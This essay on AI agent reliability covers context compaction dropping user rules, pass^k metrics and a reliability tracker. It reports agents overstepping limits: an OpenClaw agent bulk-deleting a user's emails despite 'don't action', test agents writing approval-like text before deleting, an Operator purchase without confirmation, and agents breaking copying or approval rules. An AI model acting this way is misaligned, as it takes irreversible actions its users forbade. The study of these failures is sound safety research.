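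### Remedies and their costs

Removing mistakes from the context can help, but it can also remove information the model needs. When Sinha and colleagues let Gemma 3 12B see only its most recent turns, it kept an accurate running sum for longer, and smaller windows worked better. This task suits the approach unusually well because the model needs only the latest total from earlier turns. Shortening the history made things worse in Mittal's experiment, where the models lost more by forgetting. *Feedback That Backfires* (2026), a study of small models that repeat failed tool calls, points out that clearing the context also discards the diagnosis of what went wrong. It proposes blocking the exact text of the failed call instead.

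Starting with a fresh context is also a common suggestion for retrying a whole task. *Why Retrying Fails* (Yang, 2026) cites a vendor's report that its coding agent solved 76.1% of a set of software problems on the first attempt and 81.2% within three. Three independent attempts would have solved 98.6%. Yang attributes the shortfall to failed attempts left in the context and calculates that they multiplied the error rate per step by 7.1. But agents that start afresh also solve fewer problems than independent attempts would. USEagent, one of Yang's own examples, solved 33.2% of its problems in one attempt and 49.5% in five fresh ones, when five independent attempts would have solved 86.7%. As in METR's repeated runs, an agent may fail some problems every time, which could explain the vendor's figures even if the failed attempts left in the context had no effect. Restarting also requires a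 full new run.

Having the model check itself after each step gives mixed results. Sinha and colleagues told models to check the previous total, and recalculate it if necessary, before adding the next number. Gemma 3 did better at first, but the checks filled its context sooner, and its accuracy then collapsed. Qwen3 with reasoning barely improved, partly because it made mistakes in the checks. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of agents on long tasks, reports that self-correction without outside feedback doesn't reliably improve reasoning and can make it worse.

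Outside information works much better. After corrupting the counter, Serval put a one-line reminder of the true value before each record, and the model returned to the right count within two steps in all 20 runs. Such reminders also protected the counter from irrelevant text. No run with them had a counter error, compared with 15 of 20 without them. However, another program has to supply the right value at every step. Some reminders can also do harm. When Serval repeated the task's rules before every record, the model made a mistake about duplicates within 25 steps in every run.

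Khanal and colleagues recommend splitting long tasks into short ones but didn't test it. They estimate that DeepSeek V3's success on the longest tasks could rise from 79.8% to the 92.9% it achieves on the shortest. But 92.9% would be the chance of completing one part, so if a task had four such parts, the agent would complete all of them only 74% of the time, which is worse than not splitting. The gain comes from checking each part and redoing the ones that fail. With a perfect check and one independent retry per part, success would rise to 98%, but real retries can be far from independent, as USEagent's results show.

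Khanal and colleagues tested a notepad where the agent could record observations, which were added to its instructions at every step. The notepad didn't improve any model's results on the two longest groups of tasks, and it clearly hurt some. Kimi K2.5's score with partial credit fell from 0.85 to 0.71. They blame the steps and context that the notes used up.

In *Long-Horizon State Tracking in LLMs*, Pai and Xian (2026) had OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b compute MD5, a standard digital fingerprint of a text, through 196 tool calls. Each call depended on earlier ones, and the model had to carry four large numbers from call to call. With ordinary software doing the arithmetic, 21 of the 34 runs that produced a fingerprint got it right. Another 71 runs, some of them aborted during development, produced none, so 20% of all runs succeeded.

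In a harder version, Pai and Xian replaced the arithmetic software with further copies of the model. Each copy started with an empty context and did one operation, and they took the majority of three answers. This caught most arithmetic slips but required at least three model calls per operation. It didn't stop the main model from passing on a wrong number, which was the usual reason for failure. Starting with an empty context helped the copies, which didn't need earlier steps, but the main model's success collapsed without its own earlier reasoning in the context.

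The most practical lesson for everyday agents is to let ordinary software track any value it can compute. Dana's travel agent doesn't need to remember that it has spent €1,015, because the scaffold can add up the payments in the log and show the model the current total before each purchase. The scaffold can't do the same for what Dana means by "the evening of the 11th", because that isn't in any log.

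## What is lost when an agent summarises its own history

When compaction replaces an agent's history with a summary, the agent can lose its user's instructions as well as its own earlier results. For example, the summary may leave out Dana's one-sentence instruction to pay for nothing until she confirms.

### How compaction works

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Context Compaction*, write the trigger as an inequality. The scaffold compacts the history once

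length of history ≥ α × L

where L is the longest context the model accepts, in tokens, and α is the fraction of it that the history may fill. With a limit of 128,000 tokens and α = 0.8, compaction starts at 102,400 tokens. According to Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, scaffolds usually wait until the context is 90 to 95% full. Some compact much earlier, because models use a long context less well than a short one. Chen, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Slipstream*, note that Anthropic recommends a threshold of 5,000 to 20,000 tokens for some kinds of work.

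When the history reaches the threshold, the scaffold sends it to a model, usually the one doing the work, with an instruction to summarise it. In its standard prompt, Anthropic asks for anything that would help the model continue, such as the state of the work and the next steps. OpenClaw, an open-source personal agent, uses a prompt with fixed headings, including one for the user's constraints and preferences.

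The summary then replaces the history. In Wang and colleagues' tests, a history of 100,000 tokens was on average 182 times as long as its summary. *Context Compaction Theory* (2026) points out that information left out of the summary doesn't reach the model in later steps. The full log may still be on disk, but the model doesn't see it unless it opens the file. When the context fills up again, the model summarises the old summary together with the newer steps. A rule that is missing from the first summary will be missing from the second too, unless someone has repeated it.

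Suppose Dana's agent compacts its context just before step 5, and the summary reads: "Dana needs a trip to Lisbon for 12 to 14 May, under €1,200. Flight chosen at €385, hotel at €630. Next: book both." The summary is accurate and the agent could finish the job from it, but it would pay without asking Dana because the summary leaves out the need to ask.

Ying, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Missing Boundary*, give a plausible reason for such omissions. People and models describe progress by what is done, what remains and what to do next, so a summary can be coherent without mentioning what the agent must not do. Salle and colleagues suggest that a model writing a summary picks out what it needs to continue, and that it can continue without the rules, though not correctly. The goal is also easier to recover than the rules. A coding agent that has forgotten what it is building can look at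 its half-finished files, but it can't learn from them which other files the user wanted left alone.

### The deleted inbox

In February 2026 Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta, asked her OpenClaw agent to suggest which emails in her inbox to archive or delete. She added "don't action until I tell you to", according to her post, which Willison (2026) reproduces. The agent began deleting emails in bulk. She sent messages from her phone telling it to stop, but it continued, and she had to run to the computer it was working on. *AI agents that do your work while you sleep sound great* (Goldman, 2026) reports that the same set-up had worked for weeks on a test inbox.

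According to Yue, her real inbox was large enough to trigger compaction, which lost her instruction. She wasn't sure that this fully explained what happened. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* quotes her as saying that she had earlier removed all the "be proactive" instructions she could find, but might have missed one.

Wang and colleagues modelled an experiment on the incident. They gave OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b an inbox of 460 emails, most of them from the Enron archive, and tools for listing, reading and deleting them. The user asked the agent to suggest deletions but not to act until told to. The scaffold allowed the delete tool to run without approval. When the context passed 100,000 tokens, the scaffold compacted it once with OpenClaw's prompt, and a scripted user sent a message such as "Keep going." None of the scripted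 messages approved a deletion.

The researchers took 20 runs up to the point of compaction and continued each five times with different wordings, for a total of 100 sessions. The agent deleted nothing before compaction, but afterwards it deleted emails in 30 sessions. When the scripted user repeated the rule in the first message after compaction, the agent still deleted emails in 13.

The summary kept the rule in only 25 of the 100 sessions. The agent deleted emails in two of those (8%), compared with 28 of the 75 sessions in which the rule was lost (37%). This is better evidence than comparing the agent before and after compaction, because no group of sessions continued without compaction and the agent might have started deleting emails late in the job anyway. The 100 sessions share 20 histories and 20 summaries, so the effective sample is smaller than 100.

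The 13 sessions with a repeated rule show that an agent can break a rule even when the rule is in its context. In one kind of failure, the agent wrote a statement that resembled the user's approval and then deleted an email. In another, it asked for confirmation and called the delete tool at the same time.

### How often summaries keep a rule

Wang and colleagues also planted 15 rules in long histories of three kinds: chats, work with tools, and web research. The rules ranged from a ban on sending emails for the user to a preference for metric units. In the main test, the rule appeared only in the first user message. GPT-5.4 judged whether the compacted text still stated the rule, and a human who checked 50 of its verdicts agreed with all of them. On average, 17% of the rules were still in the compacted text.

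The individual results behind that average range from 0% to 98%. A quarter of them come from two methods that don't write summaries (one keeps the last five turns, the other deletes less important words), and these almost never kept the rule. The open models that wrote summaries kept the rule 9% of the time on average, while GPT-5.4-mini, a small commercial model, kept it 50% of the time. GPT-5.4-mini also had longer histories to summarise (220,000 tokens rather than 100,000). The table shows how much the model, the prompt and the kind of history mattered.

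| Model writing the summary | Prompt | Rules kept, work with tools | Rules kept, web research | Rules kept, chats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | Anthropic's | 19% | 8% | 1% |
| gpt-oss-120b | OpenClaw's | 36% | 20% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | Anthropic's | 54% | 26% | 28% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | OpenClaw's | 88% | 98% | 7% |

OpenClaw's heading for constraints probably helps with tools and research, but it didn't help with chats. Wang and colleagues made each chat history by joining about 128 conversations, with 257 user messages on average, so the summary had little room for any one early sentence.

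Summaries also barely get longer as the history grows. With OpenClaw's prompt, gpt-oss-120b wrote 533 tokens to summarise a 10,000-token tool-use history and 631 tokens for a 100,000-token one. Retention on these histories reached about 90% at 10,000 tokens. For gpt-oss-120b with OpenClaw's prompt, it was 59% at 50,000 tokens and 36% at 100,000.

An agent that compacts early has to compact more often, which may offset the advantage. If each compaction has a 90% chance of keeping a rule, independently of the others, the rule has a 35% chance of surviving ten compactions, which is no better than its chance of surviving a single compaction at 100,000 tokens. The chances may not be independent, since a rule that has its own line in one summary might be easier to carry into the next. Wang and colleagues measured only single compactions.

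Users can make a rule somewhat more likely to survive compaction. In the same set-up, gpt-oss-120b kept 80% of rules that came in the last message before compaction, compared with 36% of those in the first message. Adding "This is an important constraint" before a rule raised retention from 24% to 38% when the rule didn't say how long it applied. Repeating the rule also helped, mostly over the first ten repetitions.

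An agent follows a rule less reliably when its history is long, even without compaction. In one test, gpt-oss-120b was free to answer or call tools in situations where six of the rules applied. It complied 73% of the time with the full history and 32% of the time after compaction, hardly more than the 28% it reached without ever being given the rule. When the researchers added the rule after the summary, it complied almost every time, so a short context with the rule at the end worked better than the complete history.

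### Why another study found that 81% survive

Salle and colleagues used a language model to identify constraints that users had stated in 44 real Claude Code sessions. It found 269 that still applied when compaction began. The next summary preserved 81% of them, or 75.5% according to a second, stricter judge. Summaries lost 6% of the specifications of what to build, 36% of the instructions on how to work, and 37% of the limits on what the agent should do or touch.

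Much of the gap between 17% and 81% probably comes from the models that wrote the summaries. Wang and colleagues mostly used small or open models, and their results improve sharply with GPT-5.4-mini. They also put each rule as far from the end of a long history as possible, whereas users in real sessions add instructions as they go.

The constraints also differ. A planted rule about metric units is unrelated to the surrounding work, so a summary of that work would not need to include it. In the real sessions, more than a third of the constraints described the product itself. Salle and colleagues' judge also accepted a constraint that the summary clearly implied, while the other study's judge required the summary to state it.

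However, retention can also be low for real constraints. Wang and colleagues tested 126 constraints that people had written in reports of software problems, and no method kept more than 29% of them. Most of the reports stated the constraint with words such as "don't" or "never", which suggests that many were prohibitions, the kind that summaries lose most easily. Nobody has varied the model, the position and the type of rule one at a time across the two sets of data, so it is unclear how much of the gap each one explains.

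Strong models can also leave prohibitions out of their summaries. Salle and colleagues had agents rebuild existing programs from scratch under three rules: don't copy the original, don't use the internet, and write an original implementation. The summary prompt included an explicit instruction to record constraints that should persist. On average, summaries by Claude Opus 4.6 still omitted 0.5 of the three rules, those by GPT-5.4 omitted 1.8, and those by GPT-5.3-Codex omitted 2.7.

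Across the three models, the average loss rose from 0.9 rules at the first compaction to 1.9 at the tenth. Part of this rise may be due to a change in the mix of models, because Opus compacted less often at the lowest thresholds and so contributes less to the later figures.

These losses hardly show in the agents' scores. Salle and colleagues varied the compaction threshold from 160,000 to 380,000 tokens, and Opus and GPT-5.4 did about equally well throughout on the tasks with clear enough results. But on one test, which asks agents to replicate research papers, GPT-5.3-Codex scored 0.38 at the lowest threshold and about 0.60 from 260,000 tokens upwards. The tests have a fixed goal and let agents keep their work in files, so an agent can recover most of what it forgets. A good score is therefore weak evidence that the agent still knows the rules.

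### Whether agents break the rules they have lost

Ying and colleagues tested what happens when a summary leaves out a rule. They put five models in simulated workplaces where a forbidden action became available partway through an ordinary job. In one task, an agent fixing a broken service was supposed to prepare to restore the previous software version, then wait for the release owner's approval. Across four such tasks, agents broke the rules in 87% of runs when the summary omitted them, and in none when they had the full history or a summary that included the rules.

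The researchers removed the rules on purpose, so the 87% does not measure how often compaction removes them. The agents also had little reason to suspect that they needed approval. A person told only to restore the service, and given a working way to do it, might well do the same. In a larger set of tasks, agents that could see the rules still broke them in 9% of runs when a forbidden action was available. Agents without the rules never broke them when no such action was available.

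Salle and colleagues found a much weaker link between losing a rule and breaking it. In the program-rebuilding runs, agents broke a rule in 0.6% of the intervals between one compaction and the next when the summary had dropped it, and in 0.3% when the summary had kept it. These figures exclude runs in which the agent had cheated before its first compaction. In the real coding sessions, agents violated 7 of the 24 dropped constraints that became relevant again (29%) and 26 of the 137 preserved ones (19%). Both differences could be due to chance. Another 24 dropped constraints never became relevant again, which helps explain why losing a rule often does no visible harm.

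Some agents break rules they can still read. In ten of Opus's 12 rule-breaking runs, the violations began before the first compaction. A typical run had about 1,400 steps, and Opus usually broke a rule in roughly the first 30. Salle and colleagues state in their main text that cheating begins before the first compaction, but their detailed counts support this only for Opus. It was true of one of the 21 rule-breaking runs by GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.3-Codex. In most of those 21, the violation came after a summary that had dropped the broken rule. But these two models drop most rules at almost every compaction, so the timing doesn't show that the loss caused the violation.

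### Storing rules separately

Wang and colleagues tried to improve the summaries by adding a sentence to Anthropic's prompt that told the model to preserve every constraint that should govern later responses. On the chat histories, this raised retention from 1% to 25% for gpt-oss-120b and from 3% to 38% for Qwen3-30B.

Storing the rules separately from the summary worked much better. Wang and colleagues used a small model to check each user message for standing instructions as it arrived. The model added any it found to a list, which the scaffold attached to the end of every summary. The list captured 90% of the planted rules in chats, 94% in work with tools and 95% in research. On questions with two possible answers, compliance rose from about 54% to between 93% and 96%.

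The test suited this method because the small model had to find instructions meant to last, and the rules began with "For the rest of this session". Wang and colleagues don't report how well the model finds rules that users phrase less clearly. It did worst on rules about actions, such as not sending emails, finding 88% of them. A product would also need a way to remove a rule from the list when the user withdraws it, or Dana's agent would keep waiting after she had said yes.

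When the user has sent few messages, some scaffolds can keep them word for word and do without the small model. Wang and colleagues' research histories had one user message per 100,000 tokens, and their tool-use histories had about nine. Lindenbauer and colleagues (2025), cited by Salle and colleagues, compared two ways of shortening a coding agent's history. Both kept the original request, so neither could lose the rules in it. A chat with hundreds of user messages would need a way to choose which ones to keep.

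### Checking a summary before the agent relies on it

Once the agent continues from a summary, its behaviour no longer shows what the summary left out, because each new step follows from the summary. Slipstream, a system from Chen and colleagues, avoids this problem by letting the agent keep working from the full history while another copy of the model writes the summary. The agent typically completes two to four steps in that time. A judge then checks whether the summary contains the facts those steps used and supports the same plan. If it doesn't, the system repairs the summary before the agent switches to it.

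In one of Chen and colleagues' examples, an agent had to remove a function from one file and leave another file alone. The agent's summary instead contained an instruction to remove the function everywhere, and the code broke. Most failures were simpler, and about 90% of them came from something the summary had left out.

With two open models on coding and web research, Slipstream raised the task completion rate by 1.3 to 8.8 percentage points over ordinary compaction. In a separate comparison on coding tasks, writing the summary in the background without checking it did not produce a similar gain, so the improvement came from the check. However, the models were small and the compaction thresholds were low, at 4,000 to 64,000 tokens.

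The check also covers only what the agent uses in the next few steps. If Dana's agent spent those steps comparing hotels, a summary that omitted her rule about payment could pass. To catch the omission, a checker has to compare the summary with her original messages. It can check statements about completed work against the log. If the summary lists the hotel as paid, the log should contain a successful payment call, which ordinary software can look up.

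Salle and colleagues saved the agent's full history to a file before each compaction and told the agent where to find it. This didn't improve scores on any of their tests, and GPT-5.3-Codex's score for replicating papers fell from 0.38 to about 0.24. The scores don't measure whether agents kept to the rules, but an agent that doesn't know a rule is missing from its summary has little reason to search the file for it.

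For actions such as paying or deleting, a block in the scaffold is safer than any of these methods because it works even if the summary has lost the rule or the model ignores it. It would have prevented all the deletions in Wang and colleagues' inbox. But a block can enforce only rules that software can tie to a particular tool, and many instructions about how to do a job can't be tied to one.

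## Whether an agent that succeeds once will succeed again

In Wang and colleagues' inbox experiment, the user made the same request in 100 sessions. The agent deleted emails without permission in 30 of them and deleted nothing in the other 70. A user who had watched only one of those 70 would not have learned that the agent might delete emails without permission. Researchers therefore run an agent on the same task several times, and their conclusions depend on how they combine the results.

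### One success in k runs, or k out of k

The measure pass@k is the probability that at least one of k runs of a task succeeds, while pass^k is the probability that all k succeed. If the agent has the same chance p of success on every run, and the runs are independent, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

pass^k = p^k

If an agent has an 80% chance of success on each independent attempt, it has a 99.97% chance of succeeding at least once in five attempts (pass@5) but only a 33% chance of succeeding in all five (pass^5). The same agent can look almost perfect or quite poor, depending on which figure its maker reports.

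pass@k is the right measure when failed attempts do no harm and the user can cheaply recognise a success. A programmer with a good set of automatic tests can run a coding agent five times and keep a version that passes. pass^k matters when every run has consequences, as when an airline's agent handles refund requests from thousands of customers. For a one-off job like Dana's trip, the relevant number is p itself. She can't let the agent pay for five trips and keep the best one.

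Both formulas apply to a single task. If an agent always solves the same four fifths of its tasks and never solves the rest, pass@5 and pass^5 are both 80%. Evaluators therefore estimate pass^k for each task and then average the estimates. If an agent succeeded in four of five runs of a task, six of the ten possible pairs of runs contain two successes, so the estimate of pass^2 is 60%.

Real agents often solve a task either every time or never. Nguyen and Fithian's *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) found this in 83% of the sets of repeated runs on METR's software tasks. Zhao cites another analysis of METR's data, in which Alfredo Merlet Echavarría estimated the task length at which four runs all succeed half the time. On average, this length was 2.33 times shorter than the ordinary 50% horizon on METR's older suite and 2.39 times shorter on the larger one. By this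 standard, an agent with a two-hour horizon would manage only about 50 minutes. The half-life model predicts a larger drop, because a constant hazard would make the horizon four times shorter.

### Four dimensions of reliability

pass^k records only whether the agent succeeded. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, propose a broader set of measures. They surveyed how engineers in aviation, nuclear power, car-making and other safety-critical fields assess reliability, and arrived at four dimensions: consistency, robustness, predictability and safety. These contain twelve measures, each running from 0 to 1, with 1 the best.

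Consistency is how alike repeated runs are. For outcomes, the score on a task is

outcome consistency = (2p − 1)²

where p is now the share of runs that succeeded. The agent's score is the average over tasks. With five runs, a task scores 1 if all five succeed, 0.36 if four do and 0.04 if three do. Two successes also give 0.04, one gives 0.36, and none gives 1. An agent that always fails therefore scores as well as one that always succeeds.

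Rabanser and colleagues wanted to measure reliability separately from accuracy (the average success rate). This is useful because if an agent always fails on the same tasks, people can do those tasks themselves, but they can't plan this way if it fails at random. But a reliability score means little without the accuracy. The formula in their February 2026 preprint also mistakenly gave every task with mixed results a score of zero. Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the team's results page, explains the correction.

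Other consistency measures compare how the agent worked in each run. Suppose Dana's agent searches for flights, searches for hotels, asks her and then pays. In a second run, it does the same things but searches for hotels first. One measure compares the mix of actions and gives 1, because the mix is the same in both runs. Another compares their order by counting the changes needed to turn one sequence into the other. Here it gives 0.5, because two changes are needed for four actions. Resource consistency falls as cost and time vary more from run to run.

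Robustness is the agent's accuracy under a disturbance divided by its normal accuracy, capped at 1. The disturbances are tool faults, changes in the format of data and tools, and rewordings of the request.

Predictability is measured from the confidence an agent reports in each run. Calibration is how closely that confidence matches the agent's success rate. If an agent reports 90% confidence on a group of runs and 60% of them succeed, the gap is 0.3, and the calibration score is 1 minus the average gap across groups. Discrimination is how often the agent was more confident about the successful run when a success is paired with a failure. Random ratings score about 0.5. An agent that reports 70% confidence on every run and succeeds in 70% of them is perfectly calibrated, but its ratings don't help a user decide which runs to check. The Brier score reflects both calibration and discrimination.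 It is 1 minus the average squared difference between the confidence and the result, where a success counts as 1 and a failure as 0.

The safety dimension covers only harm done during legitimate tasks. In a 2025 incident that Rabanser and colleagues cite, a journalist asked OpenAI's Operator to find cheap eggs, and it made a $31.43 purchase without the confirmation that OpenAI's safeguards required. Compliance is the share of runs in which the agent broke no rule. The harm score is based only on runs with violations. The worst violation in each run is given a weight of 0.25 (low), 0.5 (medium) or 1 (high), and the score is 1 minus the average weight.

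### Fifteen models on two benchmarks

Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026, on two benchmarks. The first was GAIA, with 165 questions that require web browsing, reading files and several steps of reasoning. The agent's short answer must match the stored one, and people typically get more than 90% right. The second was the airline part of τ-bench, in which the agent serves a simulated customer under the airline's rules and passes if the booking database ends up in the right state. An earlier study had found errors in 24 of the 50 airline tasks, so the team used the remaining 26.

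Each agent did each task five times under the same conditions. Temperature controls the deliberate randomness in a model's output, and the team set it to zero on models that allowed this. Results still varied, for reasons such as small differences in how servers do arithmetic under heavy load. Products that use a higher temperature may be less consistent than these tests suggest.

For the robustness tests, GPT-4o wrote five rewordings of each task, with typos, abbreviations and sentence fragments like those in real messages. The team also made tools return errors and changed formats, for example from "14:00:00" to "2:00 PM". To measure predictability, they asked each agent to rate its confidence from 0 to 100 after a task, with the whole run still in its context. GPT-4o judged rule violations and their severity. The table gives the range of the 15 agents' scores on the tracker, averaged over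 the two benchmarks.

| Dimension | Measure | Lowest | Median | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Outcome | 0.55 | 0.70 | 0.87 |
| | Mix of actions | 0.77 | 0.84 | 0.90 |
| | Order of actions | 0.58 | 0.71 | 0.78 |
| | Cost and time | 0.68 | 0.74 | 0.81 |
| Robustness | Tool faults | 0.81 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| | Changed formats | 0.82 | 0.96 | 1.00 |
| | Reworded requests | 0.76 | 0.87 | 0.96 |
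| Predictability | Calibration | 0.36 | 0.74 | 0.93 |
| | Discrimination | 0.54 | 0.65 | 0.75 |
| | Brier score | 0.43 | 0.74 | 0.84 |
| Safety | Compliance | 0.67 | 0.94 | 0.99 |
| | Harm | 0.39 | 0.47 | 0.88 |

### Consistency: the same actions in a different order

The least accurate agent succeeded in 16.7% of runs, while GPT-5.5 succeeded in 71.1%. The weaker agent still scored higher for outcome consistency, at 0.80 compared with 0.71, largely because it failed so regularly.

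Consistency also depends on the kind of work. Princeton University's *Agent* page for GPT-5.5 gives it an overall consistency of 0.84 on τ-bench and 0.61 on GAIA, where an agent can search the web in many different ways. Princeton's *GPT-5.5* page reports an accuracy of 79.5% and an outcome consistency of 0.83 on τ-bench. If the agent had a 79.5% chance of success on every task, five runs per task would give an outcome consistency of only about 0.48, and pass^2 would be 63% instead of the roughly 74% that the actual figures imply. Its failures must therefore be concentrated on a few tasks, which a company could find and give to its staff.

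All 15 agents were more consistent in their mix of actions than in the order they took them. Often this does no harm. Dana, for example, doesn't care whether the agent looks for flights or hotels first. But if an agent charges a customer before checking the stock in some runs and after in others, an interruption can cause different problems in different runs. Smaller models were often as consistent as larger ones, or more so. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models can do a task in more ways and so vary more between runs.

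### Robustness: tool faults and rewording

Every agent on the tracker scored lower on handling rewording than on handling tool faults. At the median, tool faults didn't reduce accuracy, while rewording cut it by 13%. Rabanser and colleagues call this counterintuitive because the agents can handle real technical failures but do worse when the phrasing changes.

However, the faults were a much milder disturbance than the rewordings. The team triggered a fault in 20% of calls, but their published pseudocode retries the call up to three times before the agent sees anything. The retries succeed with probabilities of 30%, 50% and 70%, so all three fail in 10.5% of cases. If the experiments ran as the pseudocode describes, only about 2% of calls returned a fault. An agent that made ten calls would meet a fault in about one run in five, and could often try again. The rewordings affected every run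 in that test. The results show that agents can handle an occasional fault, but not how they would handle a tool that is down for an hour.

The rewordings may also have changed the difficulty of some tasks. One sample question asks for the population of the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands, and a rewording mentions France and asks for the population of Paris, which gives away part of the answer. The sensitivity to rewording still looks real, because several models lost a good deal of accuracy on GAIA. On τ-bench, most recent models lost little. Rabanser and colleagues explain that the airline's tools allow only a few sensible courses of action, whereas an agent that misreads a GAIA question may follow a completely different line of search.

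### Predictability: confidence that says little about a particular run

Calibration has improved a lot. On τ-bench, GPT-5.5 scored 0.89, compared with 0.53 for Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku, a 2024 model, according to Princeton University's page on that model. Discrimination also rose, from 0.42 (worse than guessing) to 0.72. But on GAIA, discrimination has not improved noticeably across generations, and some of the newest models do worse than older ones.

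The agents' confidence ratings add little, judging by their Brier scores. An agent that reported 50% confidence every time would score 0.75, and nine of the 15 agents did worse. GPT-5.5 scored 0.844 on τ-bench, and would have scored 0.837 if it had reported its average success rate of 79.5% on every run. A company could use such ratings to estimate how many of an agent's runs will fail, but they are a poor guide to which runs its staff should check.

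### Safety: fewer violations, but not milder ones

The newest models broke far fewer rules than older ones. On τ-bench, the most common violation was a wrong charge or refund. Rabanser and colleagues describe most violations as low to moderate in severity. But for ten of the 15 agents, the worst violation in a run averaged at least medium severity (a weight of 0.5), which gave them harm scores of 0.50 or less.

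GPT-5.5 broke a rule in about 6% of its τ-bench runs, with an average severity of 0.6. The tracker multiplies these figures and subtracts the result from 1, which gives a safety score of 0.96. An airline would still want to know how often the agent broke a rule, which this score doesn't show. Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of their overall reliability score so that good results elsewhere can't hide rare but serious failures. They also acknowledge that the language model used as the judge may itself be unreliable.

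### Whether reliability lags behind capability

Rabanser and colleagues conclude that 24 months of rapid gains in capability brought only small improvements in reliability, with moderate progress on τ-bench and barely any on GAIA. The newer models added in the paper's final version were noticeably more accurate than earlier ones, but on GAIA neither GPT-5.5 nor Claude Opus 4.7 was more reliable than its predecessor.

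Reliability and capability rise together in these data. The six most accurate agents on the tracker are also the six most reliable. Overall reliability ranges from 0.69 to 0.87, so the most reliable agent falls short of a perfect score by less than half as much as the least reliable one.

Whether this counts as lagging depends on how the overall score works. It averages the scores for consistency, robustness and predictability. The three least accurate agents already scored 0.92 or more for robustness, so a third of their overall score had little room to rise. Consistency can even fall when an agent improves. If an agent used to fail a hard task every time and now succeeds in three runs out of five, its accuracy on that task rises from 0 to 60% and its outcome consistency falls from 1 to 0.04. pass^k would be a fairer test of progress, because it can't fall when an agent succeeds more often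 on every task.

The tracker measures predictability with the Brier score, and an agent that always claims to be 100% confident has a Brier score equal to its accuracy. Part of the measured gain in reliability may therefore be only a gain in accuracy.

The results are also uncertain because the two benchmarks cover a small part of what agents do, and the team used a single scaffold for each. A different scaffold can change the results. Princeton University's *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, from the same group, reports that Claude Opus 4.5 did much better on another benchmark, CORE-Bench, with a scaffold based on Claude Code, especially after the team corrected some grading errors.

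Faulty answer keys can also make an agent look less reliable than it is, because an agent that is rightly confident looks overconfident when the key is wrong. An early version of Princeton University's *Agent* page for OpenAI's o1 appears to show 72% accuracy and 0.75 predictability on the 26 verified τ-bench tasks, compared with 50% and 0.64 on all 50.

The team found that agents in its GAIA set-up could open a file containing the right answer, or find the answers on websites that host copies of the benchmark. A missing software component also made agents fail every task with an Excel spreadsheet, and failing every time counts as perfect outcome consistency. The team fixed these problems before publishing the final results. The newest model in the study dates from May 2026, so the study provides no direct evidence about models released since then.

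Rabanser and colleagues answer two objections. The first is that a sufficiently capable agent would be reliable anyway. They agree that an agent with perfect accuracy would be, but point out that current agents are far from perfect and that two agents with the same accuracy can fail in very different ways. The second is that people don't always want consistency, for example from a brainstorming tool. They reply that users can change the weights or leave out measures that don't suit their purpose. That is reasonable advice for choosing a product, but it also means the size of the lag depends on who chooses the weights.

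In *New Paper*, a post about the preprint, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan concede that their choice of measures is partly subjective, though they fixed the list before running the experiments. They also acknowledge that slower progress may still be fast, since a straight line through their results at the time would reach 100% reliability in three years. They doubt this will happen because they expect going from 99% to 99.9% to be about as hard as going from 90% to 99%.

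I find their case persuasive for particular measures, such as discrimination on GAIA, but not for a general lag. Accuracy and the overall score have no common unit, so comparing how fast they rise shows little.

Rabanser and colleagues also write in the post that an agent doing high-stakes work without human review would have to be 99.9% to 99.999% accurate for reliability to stop mattering. They accept much lower accuracy from tools whose output a person reviews, which may explain why coding assistants spread despite their mistakes. For a service that handles 1,000 requests a day, 99.9% accuracy means one failure a day, and 99.999% means one every 100 days.

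Running 26 tasks five times gives only 130 runs, too few to show whether an agent meets such a standard. To be 95% sure that an agent succeeds at least 99.9% of the time on some kind of job, a company would need about 3,000 independent runs without a failure. A user who has seen an agent do the same job correctly five times in a row has much weaker evidence, because an agent with a 55% success rate would get all five right about one time in 20.

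## What people and agents must both understand, and where this fails

An agent that has misunderstood what its user wants can give the same result in every run and be wrong every time. Much of the research on how people avoid misunderstandings builds on *Grounding in Communication* (1991), by the psychologists Herbert Clark and Susan Brennan. In their account, common ground is what two people can both take as understood, and grounding is the process of establishing it.

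What one person says becomes common ground only when the other accepts it by giving some evidence of understanding, such as an "OK", a reply that fits, or continued attention. If Dana tells a human travel agent about "the conference in Lisbon" and he asks which one, he hasn't accepted what she said yet. He accepts it by moving on to flights after she answers.

A user and an agent only need to understand each other well enough for the purpose at hand. In a flight search, it hardly matters whether "the evening of the 11th" means six o'clock or eleven, because the agent can search again, but it matters a great deal before the agent makes a non-refundable payment.

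Partners also try to keep their joint effort low. As Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley (2026) explain in *A Benchmark to Assess Common Ground in Human-AI Collaboration*, it often takes less work to say something rough and correct it than to compose a perfect message. How well this works depends on the medium. In a text chat, people can reread and edit messages, but they can't say "uh-huh" halfway through one, and a mistake may last for several messages before anyone notices.

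People are more likely to discover a misunderstanding late when they work with an agent. In a conversation, the next reply usually shows whether the listener understood. Dana's agent might make 50 tool calls, all based on its first reading of her request, before she sees a reply.

Brennan later applied the theory to computers. Bansal and colleagues describe common ground in her sense as "operational alignments", meaning that the user and the system agree about the goal and the state of the work well enough to act together, but needn't think alike or share any experience. Brennan also noted that when a system gives poor feedback, users have to check laboriously whether it understood them.

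### Twelve communication challenges

Bansal and colleagues list twelve questions that users and agents have to settle between them. They drew the list from earlier research and their own experience of building agents, so it doesn't show how often each question causes trouble. The table applies the questions to Dana's trip.

| Direction | Question | In Dana's trip |
|---|---|---|
| User to agent | What should the agent achieve? | Dana doesn't say whether she has to stay for the last session, which ends at 16:00 on the 14th. |
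| | Which preferences should it respect? | She would pay €50 more for a fare she can cancel, but her request mentions only a price limit. |
| | What should it do differently next time? | She complains that the hotel was noisy. The agent could avoid that hotel in future, or all hotels in the centre. |
| Agent to user | What can the agent do? | She can't tell whether it can cancel bookings as well as make them. |
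| | What is it about to do? | She needs to know that the fare is non-refundable before the agent pays. |
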